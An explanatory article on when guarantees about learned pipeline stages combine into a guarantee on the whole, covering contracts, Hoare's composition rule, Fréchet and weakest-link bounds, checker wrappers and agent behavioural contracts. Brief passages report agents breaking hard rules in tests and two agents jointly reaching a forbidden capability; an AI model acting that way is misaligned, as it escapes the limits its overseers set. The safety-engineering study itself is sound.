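# When guarantees on learned components give a guarantee on the whole pipeline: the weakest-link bound and its assumptions

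## What is a guarantee on a pipeline, and what changes when its components are learned?

A pipeline is a system in which the output of one component becomes the input of the next. Many systems built on language models are pipelines. For example, one model might find a document, another read it, a program compute something, and a third model write up the result. Developers often test the components one at a time and then want to conclude something about the whole. Computer scientists call this inference compositional reasoning. It is much older than machine learning and rests on theorems, but those theorems rely on assumptions made with missile parts and hand-written programs in mind.

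Take a pipeline that answers questions about company accounts. A user asks how much a firm's operating profit grew between 2024 and 2025, and four stages run in order:

1. Retrieval searches a collection of annual reports and returns a passage.
2. Extraction reads the passage and returns two figures, each with its year and currency: 412 million and 463 million.
3. Calculation turns the figures into a growth rate, 12.4%.
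4. Writing puts the growth rate into a sentence for the user.

Each stage is a component with its own input, output and test of success. Calculation can be a few lines of ordinary code. The other three are learned components, whose behaviour was shaped by training data and is known mainly from tests on samples. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for tuning such systems, treats each component as a function whose parameters include the prompt as well as the model's weights. On that view, changing the prompt makes a new component even if the model stays the same.

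A stage can pass its own test and still contribute to a wrong answer. If retrieval returns the wrong company's accounts and extraction copies the figures correctly, extraction passes its test even though the answer is wrong. Any claim about a stage therefore has to include the assumptions under which it holds.

### Contracts

A contract pairs what a component assumes of its input with what it then guarantees of its output. For extraction, the assumption might be that the passage contains both profit figures for the right firm, and the guarantee might be that the output holds those two figures with the correct years and currency. Incer Romeo (2022), in *The Algebra of Contracts*, writes the pair as C = (A, G) and argues that formal contracts are commercially useful because a company that gives one to each supplier knows before assembly that the finished system will meet its specification.

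Two contracts join when the earlier stage's guarantee implies the later stage's assumption. If that assumption fails, the later stage's contract places no limit on its output. For example, if the extraction stage receives a passage about the wrong firm, its contract permits any output.

### Three forms of guarantee

The word "guarantee" covers at least three mathematically different claims.

One kind of guarantee, a structural guarantee, holds for every input because of how the system is built or checked, whatever the model produces. For example, the output of extraction always parses as a record with two numbers, two years and a currency code, because a checker rejects anything else. Similarly, the writing stage never sends an email, because it has no permission to.

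A guarantee can also be a success probability. A component's reliability is the probability that it succeeds on a stated distribution of inputs, meaning the kinds of input and how often each occurs. "Extraction is 90% reliable" is therefore incomplete unless it names the distribution. Suppose the 90% was measured on clean, hand-picked passages. In the pipeline, extraction receives whatever retrieval returns, including tables cut in half and last year's report. These inputs form the in-pipeline distribution, and the 90% may not hold on it.

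A third form bounds the distance between the actual output and the correct one, for example by guaranteeing that the growth rate is off by at most 0.1 percentage points. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) uses this form. It defines a pipeline as a finite sequence of layers, with a distance defined on the values passed from each layer to the next, and bounds how far the final output can move when the user's input changes by a limited amount. The bound depends on each layer's gain, the largest factor by which the layer can multiply the distance between two inputs.

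Success probabilities and distance bounds are both behavioural guarantees: the first limit how often outputs go wrong, and the second limit by how much. A distance bound can hold for every input or only on average over test inputs, and the two versions combine differently.

Learned components can sometimes have guarantees that are more than behavioural. In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) report work on neural networks for a drone collision-avoidance system. They grouped inputs with known correct answers into clusters, then used a solver to check whether a network gives the same answer everywhere in the region around a cluster. They proved 125 regions completely safe and another 52 safe against particular wrong answers. In one region, every input within distance 0.28 of a given centre gets the advice "clear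 of conflict". This property holds for every input that meets the assumption. But each of those networks has five inputs and 300 hidden nodes, and a program can check whether an input is within 0.28 of the centre. There is no obvious way to express "the passage states the firm's operating profit" as a condition that a program can check in the same way.

### Series, redundancy and loops

How the parts combine also depends on their arrangement. In a series arrangement, every stage must succeed. Although the document pipeline is drawn as a chain, treating it as a series arrangement is an assumption, because the output might be right even when a stage fails. For example, the writing model might correct an absurd figure, or retrieval might return the wrong page that happens to contain the right numbers.

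A redundant system succeeds if enough of its components succeed. For example, a developer could run three extraction models and accept the figures on which two agree. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, the reliability chapter in a handbook from the US standards institute, treats this as an "r out of n" system. If r equals n, the system is a series arrangement, and if r is 1, it works as long as any one component works. If three extraction models were each right 90% of the time and failed independently, at least two would be right 97.2% of the time. That figure depends heavily on the assumption of independence.

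In a loop, output returns to an earlier stage, as when the writing model finds no usable figure and sends a reworded query back to retrieval. Lee and colleagues separate acyclic systems, which run each component at most once per query, from cyclic ones, such as repeated retrieval or several rounds of debate between models. Contracts are harder to apply to loops because whether retrieval meets its guarantee depends on the query, and the query depends on what retrieval returned earlier. Tsay (2000), in *Compositional Verification in Linear-Time Temporal Logic*, explains when such circular reasoning is sound. Suppose each component's guarantee holds at the start and then lasts at least one step longer than its assumption. Two components that rely on each other then both meet their guarantees at step one, hence at step two, and so on by induction. If each guarantee lasts only as long as its assumption,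 the induction cannot start, and the two contracts do not readily combine.

### Two older traditions

Reliability engineering commonly uses success probabilities. Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, recount a post-war report that the first ten German V-1 missiles all exploded on the launching pad or fell early into the English Channel, although the builders had taken care with the parts' quality. The team consulted the mathematician Robert Lusser, who derived the product rule: when a system needs all its components to work, its reliability is the product of theirs. A system that needs a hundred parts, each 99% reliable, is about 37% reliable.

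Suppose, for illustration, that the four document stages have reliabilities of 95%, 90%, 99% and 97%. The product rule gives 82% for the pipeline. NIST lists three assumptions behind that multiplication: each component works or fails independently of the others, at least until the first failure; the system fails when the first component fails; and somebody knows the failure distribution of every component. (Without independence, the Fréchet bounds still give the highest and lowest joint reliability that the component figures allow.)

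Guarantees for every input come from program verification. The basic idea goes back to Alan Turing, who in 1949 advised programmers to make "definite assertions which can be checked individually", from which the correctness of the whole program follows (quoted in Incer Romeo). *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) turned this into a logic. Hoare wrote P {Q} R for the claim that if P is true before program Q starts, R is true when Q finishes. His rule of composition lets us conclude P {Q₁; Q₂} R from P {Q₁} R₁ and R₁ {Q₂} R, where Q₁; Q₂ means running Q₁ and then Q₂. With a companion rule, the result of the first program doesn't have to match the precondition of the second exactly, as long as it implies it.

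Hoare's rule involves no probabilities, so the conclusion is as certain for a chain of a thousand programs whose conditions match as it is for two. Under the product rule, each added stage below 100% lowers the figure for the whole pipeline. This contrast is most of the difference between structural and behavioural guarantees on a pipeline.

(Hoare's notation does leave one gap that matters for loops. It promises R only if the program finishes, and a pipeline that retries until a checker accepts the output might never finish.)

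Preconditions suit programs that run one after another. Tsay recounts that in the early 1980s Misra and Chandy, Jones, and Lamport generalised them to components that run side by side, which led to assume-guarantee reasoning and, later, contracts in the present sense. Păsăreanu and colleagues state the simplest rule of assume-guarantee reasoning: if one component satisfies property P whenever assumption A holds, and the rest of the system satisfies A, then the whole system satisfies P. Their example is an emergency braking system in which the brakes and vehicle stop the car within three seconds whenever the input signal is "red". The remaining step is to show that the neural network producing this signal outputs "red" whenever the light is red.

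### What learning changes

Hoare's method requires a statement of what each program should do, and nobody has a complete one for learned components. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed formal definition of correctness for the underlying learning algorithms. Developers cannot check every case instead, because a camera image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 256 to the power of 1.8 million possible values. Documents are also hard to specify. A firm may report both a statutory and an adjusted operating profit, and a precondition in logic does not capture which one the user meant. Developers can specify the format of the extraction stage's output completely but only part of its content.

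The evidence for a guarantee also changes when components are learned. Lee and colleagues define the performance of a compound system as its average score over a set of sample queries, which is how most people measure these systems. An average of 90% could mean that extraction fails one time in ten on every kind of document. It could also mean that extraction never fails on ordinary tables and always fails on scanned ones, which make up a tenth of the sample. Both cases have the same reliability on the test set, but only the second gets worse if retrieval starts to favour scans. Hoare complained that programmers try a program on a reasonably wide variety of example cases and then believe that it will always work. He expected proof to replace this habit, but people again rely on example cases for learned components, though with better statistics.

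An average measured on a sample holds in the pipeline only if the pipeline's inputs resemble that sample. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) give "no distribution shift" as an example of an assumption that links a result on a model to the deployed system. They extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers on cyber-physical systems (machines under software control) and found that authors rarely state their assumptions about neural components.

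Some recent work writes the distribution into the contract. *Compositional Online Learning for Semantic Data Processing Systems* (2026), which concerns systems that call language models on the rows of a table, adapts Hoare's notation so that the precondition is the distribution of inputs a component receives and the postcondition is the distribution of items it forwards. The paper uses this notation to track expected cost, but the idea also applies to correctness. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026) reaches a related condition for cascades, where one component's output helps define the next one's input. Its argument needs either fresh randomness in the last component, independent of everything earlier, or a guarantee that holds against adaptively chosen inputs, which an average over a fixed test set does not provide.

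Learned components may also share an origin. Retrieval, extraction and writing could be three prompts to one language model, or three models whose training data overlap heavily. The same misreading of an accounting term could then appear in all three. Reliability engineers call failures that affect several parts together common-mode failures. *Product Rule*, a page in the software vendor PTC's manual, states that the product rule is invalid where they occur.

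### Why compose at all

Where possible, testing the whole pipeline is often better than testing its parts separately. An end-to-end test on representative questions measures the reliability that users care about, without assuming anything about how the stages interact.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) observes that a faithful model of a complete vehicle or drone with learned parts is generally intractable to build and verify. It also warns that a strong benchmark score for one learned model does not establish that the integrated system behaves correctly. It proposes verifying the parts against contracts and then checking that the contracts fit together.

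The more everyday reason is that parts change. With four stages and five versions of each, there are 5⁴ = 625 possible pipelines. Testing every pipeline on 1,000 questions takes 625,000 end-to-end runs, while testing each of the twenty component versions on 1,000 questions takes 20,000 component runs. A sixth extraction model adds 125 pipelines but only one component. Hoare noted in 1969 that a programmer may always replace a subroutine with another that satisfies the same criterion of correctness. Zheng and colleagues hope for the same with learned parts, so that an update does not require verifying the complete system again if the new part meets the old contract and the same obligations at its interfaces. Cimatti and Tonetta, in *A Property-Based Proof System for Contract-Based Design*, name the reuse of independently designed components as one of the goals of contract-based design.

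Testing components separately saves work only if each component's figure stays valid when its neighbours change. If a developer replaces the retrieval model, the extraction stage receives a different mix of passages, so its old 90% may no longer apply. Testing components separately also doesn't make it easier to show that failures are rare. Suppose the whole pipeline may fail at most once in 100,000 queries, and the developer adds up the failure rates of four equally good stages. Each stage may then fail at most once in 400,000 queries, and showing this takes more test cases per stage than testing the whole pipeline would have needed. Composition is worthwhile when component tests are easy to run or when many pipelines can reuse them.

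It also requires being able to run the parts separately. *What Can a Leaderboard Certify?* (2026), on agents that review biomedical literature, derives a bound on how a difference at one stage carries through the later ones, but testing the bound means running every stage from a controlled input. Published pipelines do not allow this, because researchers can recover the intermediate results from logs but cannot set them.

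## What does the weakest-link bound say?

Suppose a developer tests all four document stages on the questions that run through the pipeline, and each stage is right on 95% of them. The whole pipeline could be right on anywhere from 80% to 95% of the questions, depending on which questions each stage gets wrong. The saying that a chain is as strong as its weakest link therefore describes only the best case, 95%.

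"Weakest link" is a name for several different statements about the minimum over a system's parts. For probabilities, the minimum is the most that the whole can achieve. For some systems of ordered grades, it is what the whole is sure to achieve. (There is also a version for distances: *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* divides each stage's safety margin by the gains of the stages before it, and the smallest result limits how far the user's input may move.)

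### The ceiling and the floor

Take m stages, and let pᵢ be the share of the pipeline's questions on which stage i succeeds. Assume a series arrangement, so that the system succeeds exactly when every stage does. Its reliability R then satisfies

max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)) ≤ R ≤ min(p₁, …, pₘ).

These are the Fréchet bounds. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, apply them to pipelines of AI agents and note that tightening either bound requires more information about how the stages fail.

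The ceiling holds because stage i succeeds on any question on which all the stages succeed. R is therefore at most pᵢ for every stage i, including the worst.

The floor comes from counting failures. Stage i fails on a share 1 − pᵢ of the questions, and the pipeline fails whenever at least one stage does. The pipeline therefore fails on at most (1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₘ) of the questions, because this sum counts a question more than once if several stages fail on it. Subtracting the sum from 1 gives the floor, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1), or 0 if that number is negative.

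We can show that both bounds are attainable by assigning each question a random number U, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, that determines which stages fail.

To reach the ceiling, let stage i succeed exactly when U is at most pᵢ. Stage i then succeeds with probability pᵢ, and all the stages succeed exactly when U is at most the smallest pᵢ, because the weakest stage fails on every question that any other stage fails on.

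The pipeline's success rate reaches the floor when the stages' failures are placed end to end. Stage 1 fails when U falls in the first stretch of length 1 − p₁, stage 2 fails when U falls in the next stretch of length 1 − p₂, and so on. If the stretches fit between 0 and 1, no question makes two stages fail, so the pipeline's failure share is exactly the sum of the stages' failure shares. If they don't fit, they continue from 0 after reaching 1. They then cover the whole range, so every question makes at least one stage fail and the pipeline never succeeds.

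If four stages are each 95% accurate on 1,000 questions, each fails on 50. If all four fail on the same 50 questions, the pipeline is right on 950. If no two stages fail on the same question, the pipeline is right on 800.

### Where the product rule falls

The bounds hold for any joint pattern, including independence, so the product rule always gives a figure between the floor and the ceiling. For the four stages at 95%, that figure is 0.95⁴, or 81.5%.

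| Stage reliabilities | Floor | Product | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four stages at 95% | 80.0% | 81.5% | 95% |
| 95%, 90%, 99% and 97% | 81.0% | 82.1% | 90% |
| Four stages at 75% | 0% | 31.6% | 75% |
| Twenty stages at 95% | 0% | 35.8% | 95% |

For a short chain of reliable stages, the product is very close to the floor. The gap is at most the sum, over all pairs of stages, of the product of their failure rates. Four stages at 95% have six pairs, so the gap is at most 6 × 0.05² = 1.5 percentage points. Wrongly assuming independence can therefore overstate this pipeline's reliability by at most 1.5 points, though it might understate it by as much as 13.5 points. At higher reliabilities the assumption hardly matters. For four equally reliable stages to reach 99% overall, each must be 99.749% reliable under the product rule and 99.750% reliable with no assumption about dependence.

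The floor is useless for long or unreliable chains. As Bhardwaj and colleagues note, the floor for a chain of m stages is zero whenever the average stage reliability is at most 1 − 1/m. This happens with four stages at 75% or twenty stages at 95%. For the twenty stages, the product rule gives 35.8%, but that figure depends almost entirely on the independence assumption. The ceiling is 95%, as it would be for any number of stages at that reliability.

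Probabilities can also be multiplied without assuming independence. The probability that all the stages succeed always equals the probability that stage 1 succeeds, times the probability that stage 2 succeeds given that stage 1 did, times the probability that stage 3 succeeds given that both did, and so on. If a developer tests extraction only on passages that retrieval got right, and tests each later stage only on cases where all the earlier ones succeeded, the product of the results is exact. But the passages have to be the ones that retrieval gets right in actual use, not a hand-picked set.

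### Why the minimum is not a floor

People who call a system "as good as its weakest part" treat an upper limit as if it were a lower limit. Gilda and Gilda (2026) make this slip in *Structured Abductive-Deductive-Inductive Reasoning for LLMs via Algebraic Invariants*, which describes a system that scores the reliability of each claim in a chain of reasoning from 0 to 1. Under its "Weakest Link bound", a conclusion's score may not exceed the lowest score among its premises. But when the system records a decision, it gives the conclusion that lowest score. In their worked example, an argument about the Python programming language has steps scored 0.95, 0.85 and 0.40, and the whole argument gets 0.40.

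If those scores were the probabilities that each step is right, the probability that all three steps are right would be at most 0.40 and at least 0.20. If the steps were independent, it would be 0.32.

Gilda and Gilda rightly compare their 0.40 with the arithmetic mean, 0.73. A series system can't be more reliable than its least reliable stage, so a developer who reports the average stage score reports a figure at or above the system's upper limit. The document stages average 95.25%, but the pipeline can't do better than 90%.

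Gilda and Gilda's case for the minimum over the product is weaker. Their poster, *Your reasoning chain has a ceiling* (2026), claims a proof that the minimum is the only way of combining scores that enforces the ceiling. Multiplication enforces it too, as they acknowledge in their paper, because multiplying a score by a number no greater than 1 can't raise it. The uniqueness theorem behind the claim also requires that combining a score with itself returns the same score. This is reasonable if someone has counted one claim twice. For two different stages that each fail on 5% of questions, it amounts to assuming that they fail on the same 5%. Gilda and Gilda also cite a 2024 benchmark by Jacovi and colleagues as confirmation that a chain of thought is no more reliable than its weakest step, but such a finding would fit the product just as well.

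The minimum does have a respectable origin in possibilistic logic, which they also invoke. There, each possible world has a plausibility between 0 and 1, and the necessity of a claim is 1 minus the plausibility of the most plausible world in which the claim is false. *Possibilistic Answer Set Programming Revisited* (2012) states that the necessity of "p and q" is exactly the smaller of the necessities of p and q. This is because "p and q" is false wherever p or q is false, so the most plausible world in which it is false is either the most plausible one where p is false or the most plausible one where q is false, whichever is more plausible.

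In possibilistic logic, the lower bound on the necessity of a conclusion is the smallest of the lower bounds on its premises. *Semantics for Possibilistic Disjunctive Programs* (2011) quotes the rule that if p has necessity at least β, and "p implies q" has necessity at least α, then q has necessity at least the smaller of α and β. *Automated Reasoning Using Possibilistic Logic* (2013) also gives the corresponding rule for probabilities. If the premises have probability at least α and β, the conclusion is guaranteed a probability of only max(0, α + β − 1), which is the Fréchet lower bound for two events. Two premises at 0.95 therefore guarantee a necessity of at least 0.95, but a probability of only at least 0.90.

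The two rules differ because the probabilities of separate failures add up, but their plausibilities don't. If a developer adds a stage that fails on 5% of questions, all of which the other stages handle correctly, the pipeline fails more often. But its most plausible failure is no more plausible than before, unless the new stage introduces a more plausible one. Tests that count wrong answers measure probabilities, so possibilistic logic doesn't justify reporting the lowest of several test scores as the pipeline's score.

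### The minimum as a rule for grades

Grades that stand for guarantees on every input behave more like necessities. Kirsch (2026), in *Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers*, has a proposition of this kind, named "Weakest link". Kirsch's system answers questions about a program by translating it, often several times, into a language that a solver can handle, and then carrying the result back. One route starts from the programming language C, passes through machine code for a RISC-V processor and a language for model checkers, and ends in a language for logic solvers. Each translation has one of four assurance classes, from lowest to highest:

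1. None: no guarantee.
2. Replay: the translator gives the same output every time, with no guarantee about meaning.
3. Per-run: the translation is faithful on every program for which a check ran and passed.
4. Universal: the translation is faithful on every program that the translator covers.

The proposition is that a route has the lowest class among its translations, provided that each translation's guarantee holds and that neighbouring translations fit together in a sense that Kirsch defines. It adds that the separate guarantees don't entail any higher class. On the route from C, the compiler is only replayable, so the whole route is only replayable, however good the later translations are. (Where a check exists for a weak translation, running it can raise the class for that run.)

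The minimum is a lower bound here for the same reason that guarantees combined by Hoare's rule of composition don't weaken as a program gets longer. If one translation is faithful on every program and the next is faithful on every program it receives, their combination is faithful on every program. But two stages that are each right on 95% of inputs may be right less often when combined, because each may fail on a different 5%.

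Kirsch calls the requirement that the translations fit together the support condition. A translation is guaranteed to preserve only some facts about a program, such as the contents of certain registers. Interpreters convert the results back into the earlier language, and they must rely only on facts that the later translation preserved. In Kirsch's counterexample, the middle language has two fields, g and h. The second translation preserves g but may change h, while the first translation's interpreter copies h into the answer. If h changes, the answer is wrong even though both translations meet their guarantees. The document pipeline would have the same problem if extraction guaranteed the figures and years but not the currency, and the writing stage printed the currency.

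Even with guarantees of this sort, the whole pipeline can be worse than every part if the parts are graded on more than one scale. Kirsch also labels each translation as exact or over-approximating. An over-approximating translation may produce a program with extra behaviours. Suppose one translation is universal but over-approximating, and another is exact but only per-run. The route through both is per-run and over-approximating, which is worse than either translation alone. Losses of information also accumulate. If one step drops the currency and another drops the year, the answer has neither.

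The rule also depends on people assigning the right grades. Kirsch treats the declared grades as trusted inputs, and reports that one translation with a universal grade was wrong on programs it supposedly covered until a coverage test exposed the error. The paper discloses that language models wrote all of the system's code and most of the text, and that no human reviewed either for semantic correctness. This is a good reason for caution about the system, but less so about the proposition, because its proof is short enough to follow by hand and the logical core of the composition rule has a machine-checked proof in Lean, a proof assistant.

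In *AI Sandboxes*, Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) apply the minimum to kinds of evidence instead of components. They grade the evidence from a test environment as absent, weak, moderate or strong on each of fifteen dimensions, such as how realistic its timing is. For each claim about the deployed system, they select the dimensions whose failure alone would invalidate the argument, and they give the claim the lowest grade among them. In one example, a driving system does well in the CARLA simulator and somebody concludes that it is safe on city streets. The evidence on timing and on transfer to real roads is weak, so the support for that conclusion is at most weak, even though the experimenters had good control over the simulated scenarios. A narrower claim, that the system handled those scenarios, needs no evidence about real roads and can get a higher grade.

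This minimum is again a ceiling. Singh and colleagues write that the rule supplies "neither a probability of safety nor a lower bound on actual reliability". Strong grades throughout don't prove that the evidence is jointly sufficient either. The paper describes the rule as a licensing policy, meaning that it restricts what a reader may conclude.

Under their rule, improving any grade other than the lowest changes nothing, but improving a stage other than the weakest can make a pipeline more reliable. If the document stages fail independently, raising extraction, the weakest stage, from 90% to 95% lifts the pipeline from 82.1% to 86.7%. Raising retrieval from 95% to 100% instead leaves the ceiling at 90% but lifts the pipeline almost as much, to 86.4%.

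### When a later stage repairs a bad input

The ceiling assumes that the system succeeds only if every stage does, and the floor assumes that it succeeds whenever every stage does. Both assumptions are true by definition in a series arrangement, but a learned pipeline may violate either one.

Suppose stage one is right 95% of the time. Stage two produces the right final answer for 98% of correct inputs and, because it can sometimes correct a mistake, for 60% of incorrect ones. Out of 1,000 questions, stage one gets 950 right, and stage two produces the right final answer for 931 of those. It also produces the right answer for 30 of the other 50. The final answer is right on 961 questions, or 96.1%, which is above the 95% of the weakest link.

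The theorem still holds, since the two stages both succeed on 93.1% of the questions, which is below 95%. But users care about the final answer, which can be right even when stage one is wrong.

Stage two doesn't have to be very good at repair. The pipeline beats stage one whenever stage two rescues more answers than it spoils. In the example, stage two spoils 19 of the 950 good inputs, so rescuing 20 of the 50 bad ones would be enough. If stage one were right 80% of the time, stage two would spoil 16 of 800 and would need to rescue only 17 of 200. So the ceiling is easiest to beat in the case where people are most likely to cite it, when the weakest link is very weak.

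The same exception applies to logical arguments. If the premises of a valid argument are all true, so is its conclusion, but a false premise doesn't make the conclusion false. For example, profits of 412 million and then 463 million imply that profit grew, but profit may well have grown even if extraction misread one of the figures. So a conclusion can be more probable than its least probable premise. Gilda and Gilda's ceiling can still be a sensible rule for how much support an argument provides, but it doesn't limit how likely the conclusion is to be true.

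A developer could restore the ceiling by redefining success. They could count a retrieved passage as good whenever the later stages produce the right answer from it. The final answer is then right only if retrieval was "good", but retrieval's score now depends on the later models, so the developer can't reuse it when those models change. The developer could instead set a stricter standard for the final answer. If a user needs the answer to match its cited source, it fails when the writing model ignores the wrong passage and supplies the profit figure from memory. This kind of repair then can't raise the pipeline's success rate above the ceiling.

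Engineers sometimes build in repair deliberately, and Singh and colleagues discuss how this affects grades. Suppose a hardware interlock stops a robot arm before it can exceed a safe force, whatever the learned controller commands. The safety claim may then need evidence about the interlock's timing and sensing instead of the controller's perception. But if the interlock reads the same sensors as the controller, and an attacker can fool those sensors, the claim still depends on perception.

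A pipeline can also fail when every stage has passed its test. Suppose a passage gives both statutory and adjusted operating profit, and extraction returns the statutory figure for 2024 and the adjusted figure for 2025. Both are real operating profits with the right year and currency, so a test that checks only these properties passes. Calculation then does its arithmetic correctly but produces the wrong growth rate. In such a pipeline even the floor may not hold, although the ceiling still holds as long as no stage repairs another's errors.

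*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) gives a minimal formal example of this second problem. One agent has capability A, another has capability B, and under the example's only rule, A and B together give a forbidden capability C. Each agent passes the test of being unable to reach C alone, but the two can reach it together, so top grades for both agents don't guarantee that the pair is safe. The paper concludes that no amount of care in designing the components can remove the problem. This is right if developers test only what each agent can do alone. But a contract could instead forbid one of the agents from passing its capability on, and the safety of the pair would follow from that claim about the parts.

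*Trust a Few* (2026) proves a similar result about which parties a user has to trust for a security protocol to be secure. A combination of two protocols needs at least the trust that its parts need. It needs no more than that exactly when each minimal attack on the combination can be matched to a minimal attack on the parts, so that whatever stops the second also stops the first. Otherwise the combination can need trust that neither protocol needs alone, because an attack can exploit both at once.

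### Separating structure from behaviour

Kirsch's proposition is about guarantees that hold for every input in some class, and the Fréchet bounds are about averages. No published weakest-link theorem seems to cover both, with one part for structural guarantees and another for behavioural ones. The closest result is the composition rule that Bhardwaj and colleagues restate from an earlier version of their framework, but it gives a product instead of a minimum.

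Their rule concerns an agent A that hands its work to an agent B. Four conditions make the two contracts fit together:

1. B accepts the type of output that A produces.
2. A's guarantee, together with a condition on the handoff, implies what B assumes.
3. A's policy allows nothing that B's policy prohibits.
4. If A breaks a minor rule and then recovers, the state it recovers to still satisfies B's assumptions.

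Bhardwaj and colleagues say that a deterministic composition theorem needs these conditions. A probabilistic theorem also needs a fifth, which is that once the handoff is in order, the probability that B meets its contract does not depend on whether A met its own. Given all five, the pair meets its contract with probability at least p_A × p_B × p_h, where p_h is the reliability of the handoff. For a longer chain, the bound is the product of the reliabilities of all the agents and handoffs. Four agents at 95% with three handoffs at 98% would have a bound of 76.7%, compared with 81.5% for the agents alone.

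As before, the step-by-step multiplication requires p_h to be the rate at which handoffs succeed after A has met its contract, and p_B to be the rate at which B succeeds after a good handoff. The fifth condition therefore doesn't justify multiplying three arbitrary test scores.

Developers can in principle check the four fitting conditions against the written contracts. The fifth is a claim about how the models behave, so they can test it only by running the agents together. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran two copies of the same model this way, and the failures coincided far too often for independence to be plausible.

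## Which guarantees hold by construction, whatever the model outputs?

Structural guarantees, such as the fixed format of the extraction stage's output, don't weaken along a pipeline. The rule for combining them has a short proof, which also shows why learned components are a problem.

In a pipeline with stages 1 to m, stage i has a contract (Aᵢ, Gᵢ), meaning that its output satisfies the guarantee Gᵢ whenever its input satisfies the assumption Aᵢ. If Gᵢ implies Aᵢ₊₁ for every stage but the last, then by the sequential contract rule, the final output satisfies Gₘ whenever the user's input satisfies A₁.

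The proof is by induction. The user's input satisfies A₁, so stage 1's output satisfies G₁. Now suppose that stage k's output satisfies Gₖ. This output is exactly what stage k + 1 receives, and Gₖ implies Aₖ₊₁, so stage k + 1's input satisfies its assumption and its output satisfies Gₖ₊₁. Repeating this step takes us to stage m. (This amounts to using Hoare's rule of composition m − 1 times.)

Only the last stage's guarantee describes the final output. If extraction guarantees a currency but calculation guarantees only a number, the currency may be lost. A property established by an early stage is certain to reach the user only if every later stage is guaranteed to preserve it.

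### Enforcing a guarantee from outside the model

The rule also holds for learned components, but they rarely meet its premise. The premise is that each stage satisfies its contract on every input that satisfies the assumption. An extraction model that is right on 95% of suitable passages doesn't do this, and on the other 5% the induction fails at the extraction stage.

A developer can make the premise true by wrapping the model in a program. Suppose a program c decides whether an output satisfies G. The new stage runs the model, passes the output on if c accepts it, and otherwise returns a refusal. This stage guarantees "G or a refusal" on every input, and would do so even if the model were replaced by a generator of random text. Later stages have to accept refusals and pass them on, because otherwise the guarantee no longer implies the next stage's assumption.

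Besides type checks and permissions, developers can use a verifier that tests the content. For example, it might recompute the growth rate from the two figures or confirm that both appear in the retrieved passage.

With any of these, the user has to trust the enforcing program instead of the model. The checker has to be correct, and every output has to go through it. A permission limit also has to cover every route to the same effect, because a stage that can't send email might still be able to post the same text to a website.

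### What enforcement costs

Enforcement turns some bad outputs into missing ones. Suppose each of the four stages has a checker that rejects its output on 3% of questions. By the Fréchet bounds, between 3% and 12% of questions then get no answer. Adding stages doesn't weaken the structural guarantee, but each added stage can reduce the share of questions that get an answer.

Developers often let a model try again after a rejection. This reduces refusals but gives the model more chances to produce a wrong output that the checker accepts. Suppose that 90% of outputs are right, 4% are wrong but pass the check, and 6% fail it. If the model retries until an output passes, and these rates hold for every attempt, 95.7% of the final outputs are right and 4.3% are wrong. In practice, the share of wrong outputs would probably be higher, because the questions that cause rejections are likely to be harder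 than average.

The larger limitation is that a program can't check many important properties. It can check whether a record contains two numbers from the output alone, and whether both numbers appear in the passage from the output and the input. But it can't check whether they are the operating profits the user meant, because that depends on how to read a set of accounts, which is the job the developer needed a model for. A second model could judge this, but it would sometimes be wrong, so the guarantee would again be behavioural.

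Zheng and Yang (2026), who run a security company, treat the language model as an adversary in *CONTINUITY* and allow an action only with a complete, verifiable authorisation. Their prototype escalated all 200 ambiguous test tasks. They don't claim that authorised actions are semantically correct.

### Four conditions for chains of agents

Matching one agent's outputs to the next agent's inputs misses some of the ways the first can cause trouble for the second, because agents also take actions and may correct themselves while they work. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes contracts that include preconditions, invariants, rules on the agent's actions, and a recovery procedure. An agent must never break a hard rule, but it may break a soft rule if it recovers within a set number of steps.

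Two such contracts combine under the four fitting conditions listed earlier, which the paper numbers C1 to C4. Suppose extraction hands its work to calculation:

1. C1, interface compatibility: if extraction can return a range such as "410–415 million", calculation must accept ranges.
2. C2, assumption discharge: calculation might assume that the 2024 profit is above zero, because growth from a loss has no clear meaning. Extraction can't guarantee this, since companies do make losses, so a check at the handoff has to.
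3. C3, governance consistency: if extraction may open the archive of annual reports, calculation's policy must not forbid opening it.
4. C4, recovery independence: suppose a soft rule asks for figures in full instead of in millions. If the recovery procedure rewrites 412 as 412,000,000 but leaves 463 alone, calculation receives two figures in different units, which violates its precondition.

Bhardwaj describes C1 and C2 as standard and C3 and C4 as new. C4 seems useful because a correction that satisfies one stage can easily break the next stage's assumption.

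C3 is harder to defend as written. Developers usually give each stage only the access it needs, so extraction might be allowed to open the archive when calculation isn't, and this sensible arrangement violates C3. The combined contract also applies both policies to every action in the chain, so calculation would have to respect extraction's policy too, but C3 doesn't require that. It would make more sense for each policy to bind only its own agent. C3 would then matter only for rules that cover the whole pipeline, such as a ban on sending client names to outside services.

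Under Bhardwaj's theorem, if both agents keep their contracts on every run and all four conditions hold, the chain keeps the combined contract. The paper itself calls this standard too stringent for agents based on language models. In its tests of seven models over 1,980 sessions, compliance with hard rules ranged from 88% to 100%. A gate that blocked every violation would have produced 100% by construction, so for some models the software must have been detecting violations without preventing all of them. (The product bound for agents and handoffs, with its fifth condition on independence, C5, is the probabilistic version of this theorem.)

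### Working out what an unverifiable component must do

Some components are too complicated to verify and have no obvious checker. One way to deal with them is to analyse the rest of the system and work out what it needs from them.

Păsăreanu and colleagues (2018) started from the network and the input regions on which they had verified it. They proposed run-time guards that trigger a fail-safe action whenever an input falls outside those regions, but left open how such contracts for the network relate to the safety of the whole system. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) starts from the whole system instead.

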